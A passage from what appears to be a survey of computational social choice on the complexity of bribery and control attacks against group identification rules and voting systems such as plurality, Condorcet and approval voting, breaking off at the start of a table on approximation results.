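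For constructive goals, paying per opinion makes the problem NP-complete under CSR and LSR but easy under consent rules. Erdélyi and Yang's proof for LSR uses 3m targets, who qualify nobody, and other people who each qualify three targets and nobody else. The group starts empty. If the briber changes one opinion so that one of the other people qualifies themselves, that person and their three targets join the group. With m changes, the briber can bring in all 3m targets only if the chosen people's triples form an exact cover. For CSR, the proof adds someone who starts in the group and qualifies only themselves, and the briber pays that person to qualify the chosen people.

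Yet the exact version, in which the group must contain the targets and no one else, is solvable in polynomial time under both rules. The problem was hard because the briber had to choose which outsiders to use to bring the targets in, and here the briber can use none, since those outsiders would join the group too.

The two sets of triples in the table above show the difference. Suppose nobody holds any other positive opinion and the rule is LSR. To get all six targets in, a briber must change two opinions in the first society and three in the second. To get in those six and nobody else, the briber must change six opinions in either society, because each target needs a new approval from themselves or from another target.

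Erdélyi and Yang's algorithm for the exact goal under LSR first makes the forced changes. Outsiders must stop qualifying themselves, and the people the briber wants in must stop qualifying outsiders. The algorithm then sorts the wanted people who are still out into clusters in which each person can reach every other by following arrows. A cluster that no other cluster points to needs one new approval, which the briber can supply by having any member qualify themselves. The existing arrows then bring in the other wanted people. For CSR, the algorithm also tries each wanted person as a starter. Boehmer and colleagues also solve the version with different prices.

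Bribery is NP-complete when the briber has mixed goals, wanting some people in the group and others out. Boehmer and colleagues proved that this holds even if the briber may only withdraw qualifications, although microbribery with only destructive goals is easy. *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification* shows that the problem also stays NP-complete when everyone the briber wants in the group is already in it and only has to stay.

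The results for bribery and microbribery are:

| Goal | Consent rules, per person | Consent rules, per opinion | CSR and LSR, per person | CSR and LSR, per opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive | s = 1: polynomial for constant t, NP-complete if t is in the input; s ≥ 2: NP-complete | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Constructive | t = 1: polynomial for constant s, NP-complete if s is in the input; t ≥ 2: NP-complete | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
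| Mixed | Liberal rule: polynomial; others: NP-complete | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Exact | Liberal rule: polynomial; others: NP-complete | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |

### When prices differ

For consent rules, CSR and LSR, Boehmer and colleagues found that letting prices vary never makes a polynomial-time problem NP-complete. In a thesis, Junker found that it can under the stricter rules based on Kasher and Rubinstein's proposal. Under 2IC and 2LIC, exact bribery, mixed bribery and constructive microbribery are solvable in polynomial time if all bribes cost the same, but NP-complete if prices differ. Under IC, these problems are NP-complete even with equal prices.

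When prices differ, destructive bribery becomes NP-complete only under 2LIC. Under IC and 2IC, the briber can pay the cheapest person to disqualify everyone, which leaves no starters and an empty group. Under 2LIC, if there are no starters, everyone who qualifies themselves gets in, so the briber has to stop all the targets from qualifying themselves or make sure there are starters who object to them.

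When all prices are equal, the second approach is simple. The briber can choose someone with few opponents, pay those opponents to qualify that person, and pay that person to disqualify all the targets. But if prices differ and that person's is too high, the briber has to rely on the opinions potential starters already hold.

Suppose that several people would each be a starter if not for one cheap opponent, and that each of these would-be starters disqualifies some of the targets. Suppose also that everyone except the opponents is too expensive to bribe, and that some of these expensive people disqualify the opponents, so no opponent can become a starter. Paying an opponent turns the would-be starter they opposed into a starter, who keeps out the targets that starter disqualifies. Choosing which opponents to pay is then the set cover problem, which is NP-complete.

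### The smallest bribe as a measure of robustness

Boehmer and colleagues concede that the usual story about a briber may be questionable in group identification. They give another reason to calculate the cheapest bribe, using the example of an invented university whose scientists are trying to identify the "true scientists" among them, but every rule they try selects either everyone or nobody.

If a rule selects everyone, the scientists can ask how many people would have to change their opinions for the rule to exclude a proposed group entirely. If it selects nobody, they can ask how many would have to change their opinions for it to include the whole group. The first is the number of people a destructive briber would have to bribe, and the second is the number for a constructive briber. Both numbers show how far the yes-or-no result is from being reversed for that group.

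For a single member under a consent rule, the calculation is short. Suppose that s is at least 2, Samet and Schmeidler's condition holds, and there are at least t people. Let p be the number of a member's supporters and q the number of their opponents. A member who disqualifies themselves is t − q changes away from exclusion. For a member who qualifies themselves, there are two ways out, and the margin is the smaller of these numbers:

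- p − s + 1, if other people withdraw their support;
- t − q, or 1 if that is larger, if the member switches to disqualifying themselves.

In the four-person profile under f^(2,2), changing a single opinion can alter the group. Although a1 has a margin of two, a3 has a margin of one, and the two people outside the group are each one change from getting in. Approval from any other person would be enough for a2, and a4 would get in by qualifying themselves.

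A member's margin can depend heavily on whether bribery can change their own opinion. Under f^(5,1), a member with 40 supporters has a margin of only one, because they are out as soon as they disqualify themselves. To measure how firmly others support that member, the model should rule out changes to the member's own opinion, for example by pricing it above any budget. The margin is then 36. Under the liberal rule, every member has a margin of one, which comes entirely from their own opinion.

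Under CSR and LSR, counting people can hide the differences the measure is meant to show. Every member has a margin of one person under CSR, and everyone outside the group is one person away from getting in under LSR. Counting opinions gives more information about CSR's members. For example, in the society of fifty where everyone qualifies everyone, each member has a margin of 49 opinions. Counting opinions doesn't help with outsiders under LSR, because they can always get in by changing their opinion of themselves.

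A margin also doesn't measure how likely the changes are. Five supporters who all rely on the same rumour may be more likely to change their minds together than two who know the member well.

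## Immunity in elections with separate voters and candidates

In an ordinary election, voters and candidates are separate, so an attacker can remove a candidate without removing any votes, or remove a voter without changing the list of candidates. In group identification, deleting a person removes both a possible member and that person's opinions. Condorcet voting and approval voting are immune to some attacks on the candidates, including every standard attempt to unseat a sole winner by deleting or partitioning candidates. Neither rule is immune to any standard attack on the voters, and plurality voting is not immune to any standard attack on either group.

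No rule whose result depends on the votes is immune to bribery, because a briber who can pay everyone can replace all the votes, as in group identification.

### Twenty attacks on three rules

Hemaspaandra and colleagues compared plurality voting, which counts only first places, with approval voting and Condorcet voting. Under Condorcet voting, a candidate wins only by beating every rival head to head, which requires more than half the voters to prefer them each time. An election therefore never has more than one Condorcet winner, and some elections have none.

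Each rule was tested against the twenty standard types of control. When the attacker partitions the voters, each part votes on all the candidates, and the survivors meet in a final in which everyone votes. When the attacker partitions the candidates, all the voters take part in every round. In the simpler version, some of the candidates compete in a preliminary contest and the survivors join the rest in the final. In a run-off partition, both parts hold a preliminary contest and the survivors meet in the final.

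The table writes out each immune case in full and uses V for vulnerable and R for resistant. The attacker wants either to make a candidate the only winner or to prevent that.

| Attack | Plurality, constructive | Plurality, destructive | Condorcet, constructive | Condorcet, destructive | Approval, constructive | Approval, destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates | R | R | Immune | V | Immune | V |
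| Deleting candidates | R | R | V | Immune | V | Immune |
| Partitioning candidates, ties eliminate | R | R | V | Immune | V | Immune |
| Partitioning candidates, ties advance | R | R | V | Immune | Immune | Immune |
| Run-off partition, ties eliminate | R | R | V | Immune | V | Immune |
| Run-off partition, ties advance | R | R | V | Immune | Immune | Immune |
| Adding or deleting voters | V | V | R | V | R | V |
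| Partitioning voters, ties eliminate | V | V | R | V | R | V |
| Partitioning voters, ties advance | R | R | R | V | R | V |

Later papers usually count 22 types because they also include adding candidates without a limit, which is how Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick first defined that attack. The limit doesn't affect immunity, which has to hold whatever the limit is.

Susceptibility to control by adding or deleting voters is hard to avoid. Suppose c is the sole winner when the only voter is someone whose favourite is c. If an attacker adds two voters whose favourite is d, a majority puts d first, and a rule that always elects a majority's favourite alone must elect d. Adding the two voters therefore makes d win and c lose, and deleting them makes c win and d lose. Any such rule is thus susceptible to all four kinds of control by adding or deleting voters. The example also works for approval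 voting if each voter approves only their favourite.

Consent rules can be immune to similar attacks because they compare a person's support with a fixed quota. In an election, however, a candidate can keep every vote and still lose if a rival gains enough votes.

Partitioning the voters can keep the candidate with the most approvals out of the final. In an example from Hemaspaandra and colleagues, four voters approve only c, three approve only a, and three approve only b. The attacker puts two of c's supporters with the three who approve a, and the other two with the three who approve b. Then a and b each win their part by three to two, and they tie in the final.

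### A sole winner in a smaller field

Consider nine voters with these rankings:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 3 | b | c | a |
| 2 | c | b | a |

Under plurality voting, a wins with four first places. If the attacker deletes c, the two voters who ranked c first now vote for b, and b wins five to four. The attacker can also make a lose without deleting anyone, by having a and b meet in a preliminary contest. b wins that contest five to four and then beats c in the final seven to two.

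Under Condorcet voting, the same two head-to-head results make b the winner before any candidate is deleted. Deleting a or c cannot change how many voters prefer b to the other. In general, a Condorcet winner beats each rival head-to-head, so they still win if some of those rivals are deleted.

Now suppose the rule is approval voting and each of the nine voters approves only their first choice. Candidate a gets four approvals, b gets three and c gets two. If the attacker deletes c, the two voters who approved c approve nobody, so the other counts stay the same and a still wins. A sole winner under approval voting has more approvals than every rival, and deleting some rivals cannot change that.

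Condorcet and approval voting thus satisfy a consistency condition: a sole winner remains the sole winner in every smaller field that includes them. Hemaspaandra and colleagues call it Unique-WARP, after the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, which economists use to describe consistent choices. Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*, call it Unique-α. Most of the immune cases in the table follow from it:

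- **Destructive control by deleting candidates.** Immunity to this attack is the consistency condition in other words, so a rule has one exactly if it has the other.
- **Destructive control by partitioning candidates.** If c is the sole winner of the full election, c is also the sole winner of any preliminary contest they enter. They advance whatever happens to tied candidates, and the final is another smaller field that includes them.
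- **Constructive control by adding candidates.** If c is the sole winner after the additions, c must also have been the sole winner of the smaller, original field. The additions therefore cannot have turned c into the sole winner.

Plurality voting fails the condition in the nine-voter election because a is the sole winner among three candidates but loses to b when c is removed.

### Running an attack backwards

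If adding some candidates turns c into the sole winner, then deleting them again from the larger election takes that sole victory away. The same step works in the other direction, so a rule is either immune to both constructive adding and destructive deleting of candidates or susceptible to both. Constructive deleting and destructive adding are linked in the same way. Both links also hold for voters.

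The links don't indicate how hard an attack is to find. Under approval voting, for example, it is NP-hard to decide which voters to add to make a candidate win, but easy to decide which voters to delete to make one lose.

Consent rules have the same links. The liberal rule is immune to both adding and deleting people, whether the goal is constructive or destructive. No ordinary election rule has all these immunities for candidates, because a candidate who runs alone should win. Hemaspaandra and colleagues call a rule voiced if it guarantees this. If c and d are the only candidates, at least one of them is not the sole winner, and the attacker can make that one the sole winner by deleting the other. Every voiced rule is therefore susceptible to constructive deletion and, by the link between the two, to destructive addition.

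Condorcet and approval voting are as immune to adding and deleting candidates as a voiced rule can be. Deleting rivals can't unseat a sole winner, but adding new ones can. Under approval voting, an attacker who wants to unseat c only has to find one candidate with at least as many approvals in the pool of candidates who could be added.

### Rules that always elect someone

Condorcet voting resists destructive attacks partly because some elections have no winner. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one. No candidate beats both others, so nobody wins and a destructive attacker has no winner to unseat. But a constructive attacker who favours c can hold a preliminary contest between a and b. Candidate a wins that contest and then loses to c in the final.

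Many rules elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. With an odd number of voters, such a rule is not immune to destructive deletion if it ever makes a candidate c the sole winner when c is not the Condorcet winner. Some rival d must then beat c head to head. If the attacker deletes every candidate except c and d, d becomes the Condorcet winner and the rule has to elect d.

This can happen in amendment voting, a parliamentary procedure in which the first two options on an agenda face each other and each winner faces the next option. If the three voters above use the agenda a, b, c, a beats b and c beats a, so c wins. If the attacker deletes a, b beats c and wins. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) studies how hard it is to find attacks that add or delete voters and candidates under this procedure.

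Better-known rules of this kind are also vulnerable to control. Copeland's rule gives a candidate one point for each head-to-head win and a fixed fraction of a point, from zero to one, for each tie. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) reports that Copeland's rule is vulnerable to destructive control by adding, deleting or partitioning candidates, whatever the fraction. The Schulze rule compares candidates by the strongest chains of head-to-head wins between them. In *Control in Computational Social Choice*, Chen, Kaczmarek and colleagues give an example with eighteen voters and four candidates in which candidate d is the only Schulze winner. After the attacker deletes candidate b, all three remaining candidates win.

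### When voters adjust to the field

Approval voting always elects someone and still satisfies the consistency condition. The proof assumes that voters' approvals stay the same when the set of candidates changes. But in the nine-voter election, the two voters who approved only c prefer b to a. If they could vote again after the attacker deleted c, they would have a reason to approve b. If both did, b would win five to four, as under plurality voting.

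Menton (2010), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, studied a rule that makes this kind of adjustment itself. In ordinary range voting, each voter gives every candidate a whole-number score from 0 to k, and the candidates with the highest total win. Approval voting is the case k = 1. Range voting has the same immunities as approval voting because in both, deleting a candidate leaves the other candidates' totals unchanged.

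Normalized range voting first stretches each ballot to cover the full scale from 0 to k. If a voter's highest score for the remaining candidates is M and their lowest is m, a score of s becomes k(s − m)/(M − m). A ballot that gives everyone the same score does not count. Menton normalizes ballots because a voter who wants as much influence as possible would always give their favourite the top score and their least favourite a zero.

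In one of Menton's examples, fifteen voters score three candidates from 0 to 2:

| Voters | Score for a | Score for b | Score for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Every ballot already covers the full scale, so both rules give a 14 points, b 12 and c 8. If the attacker deletes c, range voting still elects a by 14 to 12. Under normalized range voting, the last four voters' score for b rises from 1 to 2 because b is now their favourite, so b wins with 16 points.

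Normalized range voting has none of range voting's immunities. Menton proved that it is resistant to every standard type of candidate control and vulnerable to only two of the 22 standard control types, destructive control by adding voters and destructive control by deleting voters.

Stretching the ballots also makes the attacks hard to find. Suppose c is ahead of w, and the attacker wants w to win by adding at most k candidates from a pool. For each candidate in the pool, a few voters give that candidate 2 points and w only 1. Normalization raises the 1 to a 2 as long as that candidate is absent, so w loses a few points with each addition.

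Another, larger group of voters gives 2 points to each of several candidates in the pool and 1 to c. Candidate c loses many points when the first of these candidates enters and no more when the others do. If there are many such groups of the right size, w overtakes c only if the attacker's few additions include at least one of each group's 2-point candidates. Finding such a selection is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete.

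Whether approval voting's immunity holds in practice therefore depends on when the set of candidates changes. If officials disqualify a candidate after people have voted, the approvals are fixed and the proof applies. If the candidate drops out a month before the vote, voters can change which candidates they approve, and the attacker may be able to predict how.

One variant of approval voting changes ballots so that every voter always approves at least one candidate and disapproves at least one. Erdélyi, Fellows and colleagues (2012) call this altering of approvals that voters have already given "a severe drawback" in *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting*.

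In fallback voting, a voter's approvals stay the same when candidates are added or deleted. Voters rank the candidates they approve. The count starts with first places, then includes second places, and so on until someone has the approval of a majority. If nobody ever does, the candidate with the most approvals wins. Like normalized range voting, fallback voting has no immunity to the standard attacks, and it is vulnerable to the same two types. Deleting a candidate moves lower-ranked candidates up, so they may reach a majority sooner. Fixed approvals are therefore not enough for immunity if the rule also counts a candidate's position relative to others.

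### Ties and shared victories

Approval voting is immune to constructive control by partitioning the candidates if tied candidates advance from the preliminary contest, but not if they are eliminated. Suppose one voter approves a, b and c, and another approves only a and b. The attacker wants c to win and puts a and b in a preliminary contest, where they tie with two approvals each. If the tie eliminates both, c wins the final with a single approval.

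If tied candidates advance, this cannot work. When c is not the sole winner at the start, some other candidate has at least as many approvals as everyone else. That candidate wins or ties any preliminary contest, so it reaches the final, where it ties or beats c.

How hard an attack is can also depend on how ties are handled. Under plurality voting, attacking by partitioning the voters is easy if tied candidates are eliminated, because at most one candidate from each part reaches the final and an algorithm can check the possibilities. If tied candidates advance, many different sets of candidates could reach the final, and the problem is NP-hard.

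The attacker's goal can also count a tie for first place as a win. A constructive attacker then succeeds if c at least ties for first, while a destructive attacker must stop c from winning even jointly. The choice between sole and shared winners can change whether a rule is immune, although *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2006) describes it as largely a matter of taste and tradition.

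Suppose that c and d tie for the most approvals, and the attacker makes them meet in a preliminary contest that eliminates tied candidates, so both drop out. If shared victories count, the attack stops c from winning, so approval voting is susceptible to this destructive attack. If only sole victories count, approval voting is immune, since c had no sole victory to lose. In *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2022) report that Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton suggested that eliminating tied candidates fits better with sole winners, and advancing them fits better with shared winners. When tied candidates advance and shared victories count, approval voting is again immune, because a candidate with the most approvals always reaches the final and wins or ties it.

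Yet the sole-winner and shared-winner versions of this attack have the same answer on every instance under every voting rule. Suppose some partition stops c from being the sole winner. If c does not reach the final, c does not win at all. If c reaches the final, the attacker can instead hold a preliminary contest among exactly those finalists. Since c is not the sole winner of that contest, c does not advance.

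Carleton and colleagues studied all 44 standard control types, counting the sole-winner and shared-winner versions of 22 types separately. They proved that only seven pairs of types coincide under every ranking-based rule. A fast algorithm for one type in such a pair also solves the other, but immunity to one does not always imply immunity to the other. In the example, a tie between c and d already meets the attacker's goal in one version but not in the other, where the attacker still has to act.

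When tied candidates advance, approval voting is immune to both types of constructive control by partitioning the candidates. Either type succeeds exactly when the preferred candidate c is already the sole winner, so the two types are the same decision problem.

Chavrimootoo and colleagues proved that, for control by adding or deleting, the sole-winner and shared-winner versions coincide exactly when the rule never has more than one winner. Condorcet voting never has more than one winner, so the choice of version does not affect it for these attacks.

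If a rule satisfies the consistency condition, deleting candidates never achieves a destructive goal that deleting the same number of voters cannot, because the goal must have been met already. Under plurality voting, which fails the condition, deleting one candidate can achieve a goal that deleting one voter cannot. Doubling the number of voters with each ranking in the nine-voter election gives a eight first places and b six. Deleting any one voter leaves a in front, but deleting c gives b ten first places to a's eight. Chavrimootoo and colleagues proved that such cases exist for every rule that fails the condition in some election where deleting any one voter would not change the result.

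### Parties and coalitions

In a parliamentary election with proportional representation, losing parties also receive seats, and an attacker may care more about a coalition's total than about any one party. In *Coalition Tactics*, Barr, Hartman and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who wants a coalition to reach a given share of the vote. Each voter supports their favourite among the parties that run. If there is an entry threshold, parties below it get no seats, and the coalition's share is calculated using only votes for the remaining parties.

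Without a threshold, the attacker cannot reach an unmet target by deleting parties from the coalition or adding parties to the opposition. Deleting a coalition party affects only voters who already supported the coalition, and some of them may leave it. Adding an opposition party may draw voters away from the coalition but cannot bring it any.

A threshold removes both immunities. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the coalition needs half the counted votes. Among 100 voters, 46 support the coalition's main party, 4 support its small partner and 50 support the opposition. The partner misses the threshold, so the coalition has 46 of 96 counted votes, or about 48%. If the attacker deletes the partner, whose supporters then vote for the main party, the coalition has 50 of 100 votes, which is the half it needs.

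Adding an opposition party can help the coalition by splitting the opposition vote. Suppose instead that the coalition has 48 votes and two opposition parties have 46 and 6. A new opposition party takes three votes from the smaller one, leaving both below the threshold. The coalition still has 48 votes, but only 94 now count, so its share rises from 48% to about 51%.

Barr and colleagues proved that both attacks are then NP-hard, and probably remain hard to plan even if the attacker can add or delete only a few parties. For deletion, their proof uses voters who each rank two small coalition parties first and the main party third. The attacker has to delete both small parties to send such a vote to the main party. If each small party is a point in a network and each such voter links their top two, the attacker has to solve the clique problem, which is to find a given number of points that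 are all linked to one another.

The immunities also disappear, even without a threshold, if the attacker wants a favoured party to have a certain share of the coalition's votes. Suppose the favoured party has 20 votes, its partner has 30, and the attacker wants the favoured party to have at least half the coalition's total. Deleting the partner achieves this, and the coalition loses no votes if the partner's voters switch to the favoured party. Planning such attacks is also NP-hard.

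Barr and colleagues leave to future work the case of an attacker who wants to lower a rival coalition's share. Without a threshold, reversing their two arguments shows immunity to two such attacks. The attacker cannot succeed by adding parties to the coalition or by deleting parties from the opposition, since neither change can take a vote away from the coalition.

Researchers have also begun to study control in hedonic games, where people divide themselves into groups and each cares only about who is in their own group. *Control in Hedonic Games*, by Chen, Guttmann and colleagues, considers an attacker who adds or deletes people so that a given person is not alone, two given people are together, or everyone is in one group.

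Deleting people never helps an attacker give someone company or bring two people together if a division into groups is acceptable whenever nobody would rather be alone, and the attacker needs just one acceptable division that meets the goal. Any groups that the remaining people can form were already possible before the deletion, with each deleted person on their own. Deletion can help to put everyone in one group, because the others may prefer being alone to being in a group with the deleted person.

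## How much security immunity gives, compared with computational hardness

No attack can succeed against an immune rule, even if the attacker knows everyone's opinions and has unlimited money and computing power. A resistant rule can be attacked successfully, so any protection it gives comes from the difficulty of finding those attacks.

Immunity also doesn't depend on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP. Under f^(1,t), deletions cannot remove a target's own support or add opponents. If P equalled NP, resistance would give much less protection, because every attack problem in NP would have a polynomial-time algorithm.

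An immunity that holds for all profiles also holds for any restricted class of them, and a restriction can add immunities. For example, if everyone qualifies themselves, every consent rule with fixed quotas is immune to destructive control by adding people, because no member is selected for having too few opponents. A problem that is hard in general may be easy on a restricted class, since the hard instances may all lie outside it.

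### What immunity leaves out

An immunity covers one kind of attack and one kind of goal. LSR is immune to destructive control by adding people, but an attacker may still be able to exclude someone by deleting people.

When the attacker's goal is purely destructive, a rule that is immune to adding and to deleting is also immune to any combination of the two. A sequence of additions and deletions could exclude a member only if some single step removed that member, and neither method can ever do so. The liberal rule is therefore safe from an attacker who uses both.

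When the attacker has mixed goals, a rule can be immune to adding and to deleting separately but not to both together. Under Junker's convention, LSR is immune to mixed control by adding and to mixed control by deleting. Suppose that g qualifies g and q, that q and p qualify nobody, and that the attacker wants p in and q out. Additions alone cannot exclude q, and deletions alone cannot bring in p. But if the attacker deletes g and adds h, who qualifies h and p, the group changes from {g, q} to {h, p}.

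Immunity proofs also depend on the assumptions of the model. Yang and Dimitrov assume that the quotas stay fixed when the participants change, and in the standard deletion problem the attacker cannot delete the targets. The model of control assumes that people keep their opinions when others arrive or leave. If a newcomer persuades a member to withdraw an approval, the attacker has used control to cause a change that counts as bribery in the model. Hardness proofs depend on the same assumptions, so resistance is no safer in this respect.

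### Trying every option

NP-hardness concerns only the hardest instances of an attack problem. Most instances may still be easy, and the result doesn't establish how hard an attack is in a society of any particular size. Junker writes that hardness gives a rule "at least some protection", but in a small group it may give almost none.

An attacker who can add, delete or bribe up to ℓ people can try every set of at most ℓ people. There are at most about n^ℓ such sets, and running the rule on each takes up to about n² steps, so the search takes about n^(ℓ+2) steps. The table shows how long this would take on a computer that checks a million sets per second.

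| People to choose from | Budget | Sets to check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 4,526 | under 0.01 seconds |
| 50 | 5 | 2.4 million | 2.4 seconds |
| 100 | 10 | 19 trillion | 225 days |

A thousand such computers would finish the last search in under six hours. Partitioning has no budget to limit the search, so the number of options grows faster, but a group of twenty can still be split in only about half a million ways.

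### Few targets

Attackers can often use a faster method than trying every set. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a quantity k if an algorithm solves it in at most g(k) · n^c steps, where c is a constant and g can be any computable function. The number of steps may grow very quickly with k, but the exponent of n stays fixed. Trying every set doesn't meet this condition for the budget ℓ, because ℓ appears in the exponent of n.

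Boehmer and colleagues proved that bribery of consent rules is fixed-parameter tractable for the number of targets. For a destructive goal, their method tries all 2^k choices of which of the k targets to bribe, and has the bribed targets disqualify everyone. It then uses an integer program, a set of inequalities with whole-number variables, to find the fewest other people the briber has to pay.

Let x_a be 1 if the briber pays person a, who is not a target, and 0 otherwise. For each target b, let the sum of x_a run over the non-targets who qualify b. After the bribes to targets, there are two cases:

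- If b qualifies themselves and has p supporters, the sum must be at least p − s + 1.
- If b disqualifies themselves and has q opponents, the sum must be at least t − q.

The program has only one inequality for each target, however large the society is, and known algorithms solve such programs quickly when they have few inequalities.

For example, suppose that a briber wants to exclude x and y from a society of thirty under f^(10,15). Both targets qualify themselves but not each other. Of the other 28 people, 12 qualify both targets, 8 qualify only x, 4 qualify only y, and 4 qualify neither. The briber has four choices:

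| Targets bribed | Supporters x must still lose | Supporters y must still lose | Fewest other bribes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| x | 5 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| y | 12 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| x and y | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

Each bribe to someone who qualifies both targets counts towards both requirements, so the briber only has to meet the larger one. The briber needs at least seven bribes. A brute-force search would check about 2.8 million sets of up to seven people.

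Yang and Dimitrov (2022), in *Group Control for Procedural Rules*, proved a similar result for getting people into the group by adding participants under CSR and LSR. Under CSR, their algorithm tries each possible starter and discards everyone in the pool who disqualifies that person. It then finds the network of approvals that connects the starter to every target with the fewest newcomers, which is a version of the Steiner tree problem. With k targets, the running time is 2^k times a fixed power of n, so ten targets multiply the work by only 1,024.

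A hundred targets would make 2^k far too large, but an attacker who wants to keep someone out often targets only one or two people. Even with a single target, though, destructive control by adding people under CSR is NP-hard, because the attacker has to find an opponent for every starter.

### Small budgets

A small budget helps the attacker less than a small number of targets does. Boehmer and colleagues proved that, under a standard conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, destructive bribery is not fixed-parameter tractable for the budget if s can grow with the society, even when t = 1.

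The difficulty appears when each target has exactly s supporters, so that losing any one of them removes the target from the group. Suppose six people form a ring, each qualifies themselves and both neighbours, and the rule is f^(3,1). Bribing one person to disqualify everyone removes that person and both neighbours, so two bribes on opposite sides of the ring empty the group. In an irregular network, the briber must choose people so that everyone is either bribed or next to someone bribed. This is the dominating set problem, for which researchers expect no fixed-parameter algorithm.

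If s is small too, the problem becomes manageable. For any target still in the group under f^(s,1), the briber has to pay either that target or one of the target's other supporters. If a target has more than ℓ + s − 1 supporters, the briber must pay that target directly, because the budget cannot remove enough of the others. For every other target, the briber has at most ℓ + s − 1 people to choose from.

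Destructive bribery under f^(3,1) is NP-complete, but a briber with a budget of five could plan an attack on a laptop. With s = 3 and this budget, there are at most seven choices at each of five steps, or 16,807 sequences in all, compared with more than eight trillion sets of five people in a society of a thousand.

The quotas s and t have asymmetric effects. When s = 1, destructive bribery is probably not fixed-parameter tractable, even if both t and the budget are small. Boehmer and colleagues suggest that t should be small when membership is a privilege and s should be small when it is a duty. By this reasoning, f^(3,1) suits a privilege, and it is one of the rules for which a small bribe is easy to plan.

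Yang and Dimitrov found that, assuming a similar conjecture, constructive control by adding people isn't fixed-parameter tractable in the budget under CSR or LSR either. These results describe how the attacker's computation grows with the budget. They don't protect a department of thirty from an attacker who can add three people, because that attacker can try every possible set of additions.

### Opinions that follow a pattern

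Hardness proofs often need voters whose opinions overlap irregularly. Real opinions may be more orderly. Voters who care about one issue, such as taxes, may approve only candidates within a certain range on that issue. If the candidates are lined up from left to right on that issue, each voter's approvals form one unbroken stretch, and the electorate is called single-peaked. When voters rank the candidates, single-peaked means that each voter's support falls away on either side of a favourite position.

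*The Shield that Never Was* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) proved that many computationally hard attacks become easy in single-peaked elections. Under approval voting, adding voters and deleting voters to make a candidate win are the only hard attacks that work by adding or deleting, and both become solvable in polynomial time. Under plurality voting, all attacks that add or delete candidates also become solvable in polynomial time.

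Their method for adding voters under approval voting can be seen in a small case. Four candidates stand in the order a, b, p, c and have 4, 1, 3 and 3 approvals. The attacker wants p to be the only winner and can add any of four voters:

| Voter | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, p |
| 2 | b, p |
| 3 | p, c |
| 4 | b, p, c |

To put p ahead of c, the attacker needs to add a voter who approves p but not c, which means voter 1 or voter 2. Voter 2 is the better choice because their approvals extend less far left and do not include a. Adding voter 3 then puts p ahead of a as well, with 5 approvals to 4 each for a and c. If the attacker starts with voter 1, a also gains an approval, and the attack takes three additions instead of two.

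With arbitrary approvals, two voters might help different scattered rivals, and the attacker might not be able to tell which voter to add first. In a single-peaked election, the attacker can deal with the nearest dangerous rival on one side by choosing, among the voters who help against that rival, the one whose approvals extend least far on the other side. This choice never rules out a successful attack.

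Manipulation can remain computationally hard even when preferences are single-peaked. Faliszewski and colleagues studied a rule under which each voter votes against three candidates, and a coalition of voters with unequal weights tries to make a chosen candidate win by misreporting its preferences. In single-peaked elections, finding a successful misreport is easy with up to four candidates, NP-hard with five, and easy again with six or more. They also warn that single-peaked electorates are an extreme model, since a few mavericks may vote on other issues.

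In group identification, Yang and Dimitrov used integer programs to show that control of consent rules becomes easy when qualifications are consecutive around a circle. This includes destructive control by adding or deleting people. Reversing everyone's opinions turns one unbroken stretch of a circle into another, so the duality between f^(s,t) and f^(t,s) still applies.

The results are less uniform for the step-by-step rules, CSR and LSR. Yang and Dimitrov studied constructive control by adding people when everyone can be placed in a line so that the people each person qualifies are consecutive. The problem then becomes easy under CSR but remains hard under LSR, even for small budgets. If the people each person disqualifies are consecutive instead, the problem is easy under both rules.

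### Experiments on typical elections

Researchers have also used generated elections to test how hard attacks are. Early experiments found that manipulation, in which voters misreport their preferences, often worked even when the problem was NP-hard. Rothe and Schend (2012) extended this approach to control in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*. Bucklin voting counts ballots like fallback voting, but voters rank every candidate. Rothe and Schend compared the three rules across several kinds of control and several models of how people vote, and found that an attacker could often solve the NP-hard problems in practice.

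Such findings weaken the case for relying on NP-hardness, but a high success rate among only the elections that an attacker can change is weak evidence of how often an attacker can change an election. Hemaspaandra and colleagues discuss a study in which a manipulation algorithm usually succeeded whenever success was possible. For most of the vote distributions in that study, one candidate wins by a wide margin once there are many voters, so manipulation is almost never possible.

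For a resistant rule, the winner's margin may therefore matter more than the difficulty of the search. An experiment covers only the vote distributions its designers chose, and if one algorithm fails on some of them, another might still succeed. An immunity proof covers every algorithm and every distribution.

### Attacks that are larger than necessary

An NP-hard attack problem is to decide whether a given budget is enough, but an attacker with money to spare may not need the cheapest attack. In the proof that destructive bribery is hard under consent rules with s ≥ 2, the briber has to pay at least one target in every connected pair. The briber can find a connected pair in which neither target has been bribed, pay both, and repeat until no such pair is left. Any successful bribery in this construction has to pay at least one person in each of these pairs, or someone in their place, so this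 method costs at most twice the minimum. If the cheapest attack takes twenty bribes, a briber who can afford forty can use this method instead of solving the hard problem.

*Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2026) works out which resistant attacks have this weakness under plurality, Condorcet and approval voting. They asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a successful attack, if one exists, whose size is within a guaranteed factor of the minimum.

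| Rule | Attack | Guaranteed factor |
|---|---|---|
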